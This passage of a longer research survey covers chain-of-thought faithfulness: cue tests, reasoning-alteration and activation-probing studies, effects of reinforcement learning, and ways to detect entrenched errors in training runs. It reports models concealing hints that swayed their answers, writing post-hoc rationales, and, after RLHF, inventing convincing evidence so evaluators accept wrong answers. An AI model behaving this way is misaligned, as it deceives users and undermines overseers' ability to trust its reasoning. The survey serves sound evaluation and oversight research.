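Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a model reached its answer by the steps it wrote, even though the mathematicians who trained DeepSeek's verifier could tell a valid proof from an invalid one. A model could guess that the triangle with legs of 5 and 12 has a perimeter of 34, then write that the third side is 17. It could also get the correct perimeter, 30, by using the area formula, then write a correct derivation. Both rationales would be unfaithful, but a grader would approve the second. To test faithfulness, researchers plant a cue in the question, alter the reasoning, or read the model's internal activations before the reasoning begins.

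### Planting a cue

In a cue test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint toward a particular answer. Suppose the model answers 30 to the plain triangle question but 34 when the prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is 34. The remark probably changed the answer, and a rationale that includes only the claim that the third side is 17 omits that cause.

In an early demonstration, Turpin et al. (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) gave models prompts with cues that favored particular answers, such as worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models followed these cues without mentioning them and wrote plausible arguments for the favored answers.

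*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) counts a rationale as faithful only if it names the cue as a relevant factor. If the model mentions the cue, dismisses it and follows it anyway, the rationale is unfaithful. In many of the study's unfaithful rationales, the model reasoned accurately toward the right answer and then gave the cued one, much as the STaR model argued for an airport and answered "train station".

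Chen, Benton and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that reasoning models given cue tests also often failed to disclose the cue's influence. Disclosure improved early in reinforcement learning on final answers, then leveled off far from complete. A reward based only on the final answer does not depend on whether the model discloses a cue. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) cites the study as evidence that training with reasoning does not reliably make rationales faithful.

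Results also depend on which text researchers check, since many reasoning models write a long thinking text and then a short visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text in nearly 88% of these cases, but in 55.4% it did so only there. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither text. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a wider gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and none of its answers. Those two figures come from keyword matching, though, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

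A cue test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. A model's rationale may mention that cue, such as a professor's remark, and still misstate what else led to the answer.

### Altering the reasoning

Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing them and having the model answer again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut rationales short, inserted mistakes, or replaced the text with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the steps.

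In their study of 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues turned the first of these tests into a score. They cut a rationale of *T* tokens after each token *k* and measured the probability *p*ₖ that the model would still give its original answer:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 from the first token to the last, the score is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the end and then jumps to 0.95, the score is about 0.43 (using natural logarithms).

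Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted whole passages of flawed reasoning into the thinking of 12 open models. OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly wrong argument for each of 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, logic, law and other subjects. The researchers put the argument right after the marker that opens the tested model's thinking, so the model continued as if it had written the passage itself.

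To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions. First, both with and without the planted passage, its reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion, unless it openly explained why the conclusion changed. Second, the passage had to change the conclusion of either the model's later reasoning or its answer. The researchers left out problems where the passage supported the answer the model already favored.

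The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B was faithful most often (73.3%) and Magistral-Small least often (26.1%). Faithfulness was lowest on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest on legal questions (70.2%). Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the planted passage. For example, if the passage gave the third side as 17, a model might continue with 13 and answer 30 without comment. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. The answer is right, but a reader cannot tell from the text why the model abandoned 17.

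A model can reason well and still score low. Most readers would want a model to point out the planted mistake and return to its original answer, but this also counts as a failure under a literal reading of the second condition, because neither conclusion has changed.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's answer in its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token, before it had written anything. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. They then subtracted the average activations before a "no" from the average before a "yes". This difference, called a probe, can predict a model's answer to a new question from how closely the model's activations match it.

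The researchers measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. On questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behavior, the AUC was above 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88. Writing a rationale also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

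A probe's direction might predict the answer without causing it. To test this, Cox and colleagues added the direction to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. This flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same size, and the rationales changed to match. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Steering flipped few answers in a reasoning model the team also tried.

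There is some evidence that reasoning models also make decisions early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that activations from before a model's visible thinking began could predict whether it would call a tool (an outside program). Steering these activations changed some of the decisions, while steering in an unrelated direction changed none.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a model that seemed to decide only as it reasoned. Qwen3-8B read a group conversation and had to choose whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 that a simple classifier achieved using only the words of the conversation. This baseline matters because a probe can succeed just by picking up features of the question. The probe's AUC stayed near 0.66 through three quarters of the rationale and reached 0.98 at the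 end. On longer conversations, the probe did find a modest early signal beyond the text.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Han and colleagues compared differently trained versions of two models. The table shows how often each version was faithful.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | Not tested |
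| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a whole coherent text, while reinforcement learning rewards only the format and the final answer. But this does not explain why reinforcement learning alone left MiMo's score almost unchanged. Part of the drop could also be due to models recovering better from planted errors. Recovery lowers the score unless the passage first changes the model's conclusion and the model explains the change.

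*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that models trained for long enough in synthetic experiments learned to skip intermediate steps, and warns that prolonged fine-tuning may reduce faithfulness in the same way.

Yu and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the model's answers reliably came to depend more on the rationale. When accuracy rose by less, the answers tended to become less dependent on it, and on 18 of the 40 tasks the final CIR score was below 0.1. The researchers then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where the rationale had little influence, accuracy improved about as much as it had with reasoning, so the model did not need the written steps to learn those tasks.

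A rationale can become more informative while the model relies on it less. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe a picture's technical quality and then score it. They measured how well the pictures' ranking by score matched human ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Then they replaced each rationale with one the model had written about a different picture.

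| Model | Own rationale | Rationale for another picture |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Same model, rewarded for ranking pictures | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, untrained | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Same model, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.82 | 0.39 |

The untrained models followed the wrong text, while the smaller trained model almost ignored it. Yet when the untrained 7-billion-parameter model received the trained model's rationales, its result rose from 0.60 to 0.86. These models could judge the picture directly, so the finding may not apply to problems that need several steps.

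Li and colleagues also showed that training can create or remove reliance on a cue, in this case a preliminary rating added to each prompt. When high ratings went with good pictures in about 90% of the training examples, following the ratings earned reward, and the model learned to follow them. Reversing the ratings in the test then reduced its result from 0.88 to −0.01. When the ratings were random during training, the model learned to ignore them, although it had followed them beforehand.

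### Rewarding faithfulness directly

If outcome-only rewards don't depend on whether a rationale is faithful, training could reward faithfulness directly. Mendi and Bent tried this by giving Qwen3-8B a 30% bonus for correct decisions that would have changed if its rationale had been cut off partway. The bonus did not measurably increase faithfulness.

They attribute the failure to how they measured dependence. Without reasoning, the original model chose to speak almost every time, so any damage to the rationale pushed it toward speaking. Cutting the rationale in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the whole rationale with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the apparent dependence was therefore on having some reasoning text at all, so a model could earn the bonus whatever the text contained.

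The difference between the two figures, 12.6 points, is a better estimate of how much the content mattered. After training with the bonus, this difference ranged from 6.3 to 11.0 points across three runs. After training for accuracy alone, it ranged from −7.0 to 11.0 points, also across three runs. The results vary too much between runs for three of each to show that the bonus had any effect.

Neither reward clearly improved the decisions. In the original runs, all rollouts received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, so these groups provided no training signal for GRPO, even when every rollout made the same mistake. More varied sampling reduced the share of such groups to about 3 in 16 but did not raise performance.

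Other attempts have had mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that models that work with images and text generally became less faithful during reinforcement learning. When the reward also required the rationale to be consistent with the right answer, the models converged on shortcuts. Yu and colleagues raised their models' CIR score without losing accuracy by adding the score to the reward. A small amount of fine-tuning on good rationales before reinforcement learning also raised it.

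Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that cutting or corrupting a rationale changes the information in it as well as the reasoning. They found that rewards based on such changes encouraged less informative rationales and less self-correction. After training with the CIR reward, Gemma-3-4B solved 34.2% of unfamiliar puzzles, down from 37.0% before.

Their own method scrambles the order of the reasoning steps without removing any. Among rollouts with right answers, it gives more reward to those whose answer becomes less probable after scrambling. After this training, Gemma-3-4B solved 46.8% of the unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 41.8% after training on answers alone. In cue tests, it acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that had changed its answer, up from 20.2% with the best alternative reward. This is good evidence that training can improve faithfulness, but the model still did not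 acknowledge about two thirds of these hints. An answer can also depend on the order of false steps, so the reward does not guarantee valid reasoning.

### Arguments that convince people

When people's approval determines the reward, training can make wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the policy is then trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

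On the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how evaluators checked code.

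| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators' approval rates were 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the trained models' answers, although those answers were hardly more often correct. Lack of effort does not explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

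The original reading model's errors were often easy to spot, for example when it defended one answer and then gave the other. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answer, invented more convincing evidence and selected quotations that supported it. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Consistency between reasoning and answer, one of the conditions in RFEval, therefore does not rule out a persuasive error.

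When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading answers came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

### Motivated reasoning

Reasoning can be biased even when the rationale reports it faithfully. Howe and Carroll use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning that works toward a desired conclusion by emphasizing the points in its favor and downplaying those against it.

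The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on tasks such as choosing between a small payoff now and a larger one later. They rewarded one version for recommending the immediate payoff, then gave it written principles that favored long-term benefit. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed such principles less and less, and its reasoning increasingly twisted them to fit the choice it had learned. In one rationale, it dismissed the later reward with "I may not even need it in a year". The same pattern appeared in all five settings they tested, including one where the model learned to comply with harmful requests.

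In the payoff task, the reward depended on the recommendation and the format, so training did not directly teach the model to make excuses. A model judge rated how motivated each rationale was on a five-point scale. One researcher independently rated 50 of the rationales and came within one point of the judge on 46.

The set-up probably encouraged motivated reasoning. Outside the harmful-request setting, the prompt told the model to say what it thought was right before going through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. The model obeyed more often with a stricter prompt, but motivated reasoning still usually increased during training. Howe and Carroll tested only one model, ran each experiment once, and used training data that conflicted entirely with the later instructions.

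### When correcting a step does not correct the answer

Correcting a false step should correct a wrong answer if the step produced it, but may change nothing if the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the step. Suppose that 100 rollouts answer 34 and all of them put the third side at 17, but that step produced the answer in only 20. Changing 17 to 13 everywhere would then correct at most 20 answers, unless the new text also led the model to a different answer in some of the other 80. In the rest, the model could ignore the correction or generate another argument for 34.

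When Cox and colleagues replaced the whole rationale with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But a misleading rationale changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. A model that does not need its own rationale can therefore still respond to a different one, so correcting a rationale can work, but not reliably. The picture-scoring results suggest that training can make such corrections less reliable, since the smaller trained model hardly reacted even to a rationale about the wrong picture.

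A correction may also fail because the wrong answer is still written at the end. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct working followed by a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. In smaller models, correcting the third side to 13 may achieve little if the answer on the last line is still 34. The same effect can mislead researchers who test faithfulness by altering the end of a rationale, because the model may copy the answer line without using the steps before it.

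Process rewards have a similar weakness. If a grader penalizes the statement that the third side is 17, training makes that statement less likely, but whatever actually led the model to 34 may remain. The problem is harder to detect when the written steps are valid. A model might get 30 from the area formula, or recall it, as Mang and colleagues suspect models do when they write miracle steps, and then write a correct derivation. Both the answer and the steps would pass grading, so training would reinforce the hidden method along with the derivation. The false rule would produce a wrong answer only on a triangle where it fails, and even then the model might write an argument to match that answer.

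## Detecting entrenched errors

Developers usually watch average accuracy and reward during training, and both can look good while errors become entrenched. Suppose a model trains on 100 problems. On 60 of them its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, on 20 it falls from 60% to 10%, and on the last 20 it stays at zero. Average accuracy rises from 42% to 56%, although the model now rarely solves 20 problems that it used to solve more often than not. If the reward comes from a majority vote, it can rise on those 20 problems too, because the rollouts now agree on a wrong answer. And if a false rule replaces a valid method but gives the same answers, neither accuracy nor reward changes, even when answers are graded against a key.

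Different errors therefore call for different instruments.

| Instrument | What it takes in | What it reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of rationales | Rationales with right answers, and a person or model to check them | The share that are flawed | Flaws that the checker also overlooks |
| Flip rate and match rate | The model's own answers over time | Problems on which one answer has taken over after a contest | Whether that answer is right |
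| Model Collapse Step | A short training run on a copy of the model | Whether confidence tracks correctness overall | Which problems are affected |
| Trusted answers | Known answers to a sample of problems | Problems that the model is losing | Invalid methods that give right answers |

### Auditing right answers

An audit takes a sample of rationales with right answers and counts how many contain an invalid step. Even experts find this hard. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first error, if any, in solutions by 12 open models. The experts hesitated so much over the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, which left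 3,400.

Of the remaining right answers, 3.5% had flawed reasoning on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A developer can therefore learn little about a run on hard problems by auditing easy ones.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the same task to models. The table shows how five of them did on Omni-MATH.

| Checker | Flawed solutions in which it found the first error | Sound solutions it accepted |
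|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 0.9% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0% | 0.8% |

The last two models are useless as checkers because one accepted nearly everything and the other rejected nearly everything. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls these under-critical and over-critical mistakes. The middle column understates how often a checker detects flawed solutions, because a checker that rejects one but points to the wrong step gets no credit.

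For an audit, correctly flagging flawed solutions matters more than finding the exact step where each one goes wrong. To test how well checkers flag such solutions, Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench from the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers. They measured precision, the share of a checker's flags that are justified, and recall, the share of flawed solutions that it flags.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
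|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.0% | 43.8% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught almost every flawed solution, but nearly a third of its flags were false, often because it flagged harmless slips. Its precision would be lower in a run where a smaller share of right answers were flawed. ProcessBench contains 1,700 solutions with right answers, of which 521 are flawed. If FlawedPositiveBench uses all 1,700, the model flagged about 19% of the sound ones. At that rate, in a run where only 5% of right answers were flawed, 21% of its flags would be correct.

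On harder material, many checkers make the opposite mistake and accept faulty steps. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts spend over 500 hours marking every step in 200 solutions that three leading models of 2025 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. The experts accepted a step only if it was both correct and properly justified. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weak checkers accepted almost every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound steps but caught only about 14% of the faulty ones. In one case, a solution proved an equation for a single input and then claimed that it held in general, and the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment.

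GPT-5 did much better, scoring 85.8 for judging individual steps. Longer reasoning also raised the open model gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote over several quick verdicts made almost no difference. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a stricter rule, rejecting a proof if any of several runs flags a step. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If each run independently flags 5% of sound proofs, eight runs will reject 34% of them.

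Some step checkers learn from labels that can mark faulty steps as correct. Math-Shepherd, which Zheng and colleagues tested, learned to rate a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer, so a false rule that gives right answers earns a high rating. On Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd found the first error in 14.2% of flawed solutions, compared with 29.8% for a checker of similar size trained on human-labeled steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports that a checker trained on pseudo-labels did very badly on ProcessBench.

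Checkers have been tested less outside mathematics, and their results there have been worse. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which has a panel of models audit rationales, notes that few datasets exist for the task. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), Ma, Shi and colleagues trained checkers to find false sentences in answers to everyday search queries. The best checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.34.

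### Correcting the count

An imperfect checker can still give a good estimate of how common flaws are if its error rates are known. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the share of flawed rationales that it flags, and *c* its specificity, the share of valid ones that it passes. If π is the true flawed share, the share that it flags, *f*, consists of the flaws it catches and the valid rationales it wrongly rejects:

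$$f = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Suppose a checker flags the rationales behind 40% of a model's right answers as flawed, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75. The true share of flawed rationales is then (0.40 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. Out of 1,000 rationales, about 231 are flawed. The checker correctly flags 208 of these and wrongly flags 192 of the 769 valid ones, for a total of 400.

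The denominator is *J* from the discussion of noisy rewards, the rate at which a checker accepts valid rationales minus the rate at which it accepts flawed ones. The closer *J* is to zero, the less informative the flagged share is.

Specificity matters most when flaws are fairly rare. A checker with a specificity of 0.75 would flag a quarter of the rationales even if all of them were valid. In the example, the true rate of flawed rationales would be 9% if the specificity were 0.65, and 33% if it were 0.85. A developer who measures specificity on the wrong kind of problem can therefore badly misestimate that rate.

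If a checker is accurate, correcting for its mistakes changes the estimated rate of flawed reasoning only slightly. Ding and colleagues sampled solutions from three models, and Qwen3-32B flagged flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of those with correct answers. If Qwen3-32B is as accurate on these solutions as it was on FlawedPositiveBench, the true range is about 15% to 39%.

Sampling adds another error. If experts find 60 flawed rationales among 200, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% margin of

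$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 percentage points either way. Correcting for the checker widens the margin, because it divides the sampling error by *J*. In the earlier example, with 200 rationales, the 23% has a margin of about 10 points, even if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. The formula for the margin also assumes independent rationales, so the sample should contain one rationale per problem, not 20 attempts at each of ten problems.

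Small audits can only catch large discrepancies. Ding and colleagues checked their model judge by reading 20 correct answers from each of three tests. On the 2024 AIME, the judge had flagged 15.5% of the correct answers from a conventionally trained 32-billion-parameter model, and the researchers found flaws in 4 of 20, or 20%. The two rates are consistent, but 4 in 20 is compatible with any true rate from about 8% to 42%.

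Audits are also hard to compare over time, because training can change the checker's error rates. Suppose that 30% of correct answers have flawed rationales throughout a run and that the checker passes 95% of valid rationales. At the start, it catches 90% of the flawed ones. By the end, the model's mistakes are more convincing, as they were in Zhou's experiment with a self-judging model, and the checker catches only 50%. The share of rationales it flags falls from 30.5% to 18.5%. A developer who still assumed the checker caught 90% would wrongly conclude that the flawed share had fallen from 30% to 16%.

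### Alarms that need no answer key

Audits are too slow to run at every step. When the reward comes from voting, a program can instead watch how the votes change. Lin and colleagues, who studied how right answers die out under majority voting, defined two measures for this. The match rate is the share of the *K* rollouts on a problem that give the winning answer:

$$\mathrm{MR}_t = \frac{\text{votes for the winning answer}}{K}$$

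The flip rate is the share of the last *W* votes in which the winning answer $\hat y$ differed from the one before:

$$\mathrm{FR}_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_s \neq \hat y_{s-1}\big]$$

They set *W* to 5. (They also use "match rate" for the share of problems whose winning answer is correct, which does require a key.)

Neither measure is informative alone, because a high match rate could come from an easy problem and a low flip rate could come from a model that was never in doubt. Lin and colleagues therefore look for problems where answers competed before the model became certain. They permanently mark a problem as contested once its flip rate exceeds 0.3, which takes at least two changes in five votes. If the average match rate over the last five votes then exceeds 0.5, they classify the problem as high-risk.

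Here is how this could work on the triangle problem, where 30 is right and 34 is wrong.

| Vote | Winning answer | Match rate | Flip rate | Average match rate, last five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.38 | | |
| 2 | 34 | 0.40 | | |
| 3 | 30 | 0.39 | | |
| 4 | 34 | 0.42 | | |
| 5 | 34 | 0.50 | | 0.42 |
| 6 | 34 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 34 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
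| 9 | 34 | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.72 |

The alarm goes off at the seventh vote, when up to 28% of rollouts could still be right. If 30 and 34 were swapped in the table, every other number would stay the same, and the alarm would go off while the model was learning the right answer. A developer can therefore use the alarm to choose which problems to check, but not to determine which answer is right.

In the experiments, the flip rate peaked and collapsed before accuracy on the test problems visibly dropped. On MATH-500, right answers could still prevail over wrong ones for about the first third of training, or 10 of 30 passes through the problems. If each problem comes up once per pass, the first full flip-rate reading is available after six passes, which leaves about four passes to intervene.

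For many problems, the alarm comes too late. Lin and colleagues found that on about 70% of the problems the model could solve at first but later lost, a wrong answer already had at least half the votes early in training. The alarm also misses wrong answers that lead from the start, because a winning answer that never changes never counts as contested. Lin and colleagues found the signals most useful when a model initially solved about 30% to 70% of the problems.

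The right threshold depends on the number of votes in each round. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model always favors one 60% to 40%. With nine votes per round, the less likely answer wins 27% of the time, so about 39% of consecutive rounds have different winners even though the model has not changed. With 65 votes, the winner differs only about 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues used 64 votes, and their threshold of 0.3 would constantly mark problems as contested in a run with nine votes per round.

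### Letting a copy collapse

Majority voting works only if the model's confidence tracks correctness. To test this quickly, He et al. train a copy of the model by majority vote and record the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%.

Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that would get the same reward from the vote as from the answer key. When all the rollouts on each problem give the same wrong answer, the vote gives every rollout 1 and the key gives every rollout 0, so reward accuracy is zero. Before training reaches that point, reward accuracy can be misleadingly high. Suppose two of eight rollouts on the triangle problem answer 34, one gives the correct answer, 30, and the other five give five different wrong answers. The vote rewards the two that answered 34, while the key would reward only the one that answered 30. The rewards differ for those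 three rollouts but are 0 either way for the other five, so reward accuracy is 62.5% even though the pseudo-label is wrong. He and colleagues also track label accuracy, the share of problems whose pseudo-label is right, which would count this problem as a failure.

The test covered seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. The test predicted these gains better than a common estimate of a model's potential, the difference between its scores with one attempt and with 256 attempts on the 2024 AIME. Allowing many attempts is also uninformative on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will eventually pick the right option.

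The test needs little compute because its settings speed up collapse. The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, 662 steps in total. He and colleagues estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on the full problem set with an answer key. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable when the settings changed. But three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. Seven models are too few to show how well the test separates similar ones.

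He and colleagues describe the test as requiring no answer key. That is true of the training, but to measure reward accuracy a developer needs the true answers to at least a sample of the problems. The test also gives only a single number for a model and a set of problems, so a model could last for hundreds of steps and still entrench a wrong answer on every problem about right triangles.

### Tracking trusted answers

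A small set of trusted answers can show which problems a model is getting worse at, if the developer tracks each problem separately. Some of the problems in this set have to come from the training data, because that is where false pseudo-labels reinforce wrong answers. The reward must not depend on the trusted answers to those problems, or the model will be trained differently on them than on the rest.

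Lin and colleagues compared each problem's average accuracy over the first three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with its average over the last five, and sorted the problems into six categories.

| Category | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
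| Marginal degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginal stable | 15% to 70% | At most 15 points lower, or higher |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

The category names can mislead. If accuracy on a problem rises from 20% to 100%, the problem counts as "marginal stable", not "learned". If it falls from 90% to 65%, the problem meets the conditions for both "stable always right" and "degraded". Plotting accuracy on each problem avoids these difficulties.

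All the figures should also come from the same checkpoints. Lin and colleagues report that the Llama model got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, losing an average of 63 points of accuracy on them. That alone would lower the overall average by 34 points, yet the reported average rose by 8, so the two results can hardly describe the same stage of training.

Averaging over several checkpoints reduces false alarms. Suppose a model has a constant 50% chance of solving each of 200 problems. If a developer samples 16 rollouts per problem at each of two checkpoints, the measured solve rate will drop by more than 20 percentage points on about 22 problems through chance alone. Comparing the average of three early checkpoints with the average of five late ones reduces this to about 3 problems.

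Comparing a model's answers with trusted ones won't detect an invalid method that gives right answers unless the problem set includes cases where the method fails. For example, adding the triangle with legs of 3 and 4 would expose the invalid area formula without anyone reading a rationale.

### Monitoring one run

Suppose a developer plans to train a model by majority vote on 10,000 mathematics problems. The following routine would be reasonable, though the numbers depend on the budget.

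1. Choose 200 training problems at random, find trusted answers to them, and keep those answers out of the reward. Add variants on which known false rules fail.
2. Train a copy of the model until it collapses, using the trusted answers to measure reward accuracy. If it collapses within a few dozen steps, voting is probably the wrong reward for this model and these problems.
3. Have experts mark rationales with right answers until they have about 100 flawed and 100 valid ones, then measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity on these.
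4. During training, record the match rate and flip rate of every problem at every vote. Also count how many problems have the same winning answer, because a model that answers 1 to everything has a perfect match rate and no flips.
5. Every 50 steps, sample 16 rollouts on each trusted problem and plot its accuracy. If the reward is rising while label accuracy on these problems falls, stop the run and find out why.
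6. At the start, middle and end, audit 200 right answers from different problems and correct the flagged share. Each time, have experts mark a new batch that includes rationales the checker passed, and measure its error rates again.

This routine would still miss rare errors. A false belief that affects 2% of the problems has a 98% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200, but one that affects 0.1% has only an 18% chance. The routine would also miss cases where the model used a shortcut to reach its answer but wrote a valid derivation that doesn't mention it, which only tests of faithfulness could reveal.

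The most serious gap in detection arises when the model and the checker make the same error, and replacing the checker may not close it. *ReFlect* (2026) compared nine ways of checking answers, including tools and a different model, on 300 problems. The checker accepted wrong answers at much the same rate throughout, and the paper concludes that the difficulty lies in the task itself. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own or Claude's.

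Correcting the flagged share for the checker's sensitivity does not account for errors that the checker and the experts share, because sensitivity is measured on flaws the experts recognized. If the experts also miss an error, they will mark the rationale as valid, and the checker will appear more accurate for accepting it. Benchmarks have a similar bias. Zheng and colleagues discarded the 30% of solutions on which experts could not agree, so a checker's score on the rest may overstate how well it handles disputed steps. A variant problem can expose a shared error only if its answer comes from a source that does not depend on the same belief, such as a measurement or an exact calculation.

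## Changing the training so that flawed reasoning is not rewarded

A developer can also use a checker that finds flawed reasoning in an audit to help set the reward. For example, the developer can give a lower reward to rationales that use the area formula to find a perimeter, instead of only counting them. But training then pushes the model to satisfy the checker, so a weakness in the checker that would only distort an audit can affect what the model learns.

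The idea of giving feedback on reasoning steps predates today's reasoning models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared it with feedback on answers for grade-school problems. Both gave similar accuracy, but sound reasoning behind the right answers required feedback on steps or a learned grader that imitated it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps in solutions to harder competition problems. A grader trained on these labels was better at picking a right solution out of many than one trained on final answers. They used the graders only to choose among finished solutions, so the experiment did not test the effect of training a model to score well with a step grader.

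### A penalty for flawed right answers

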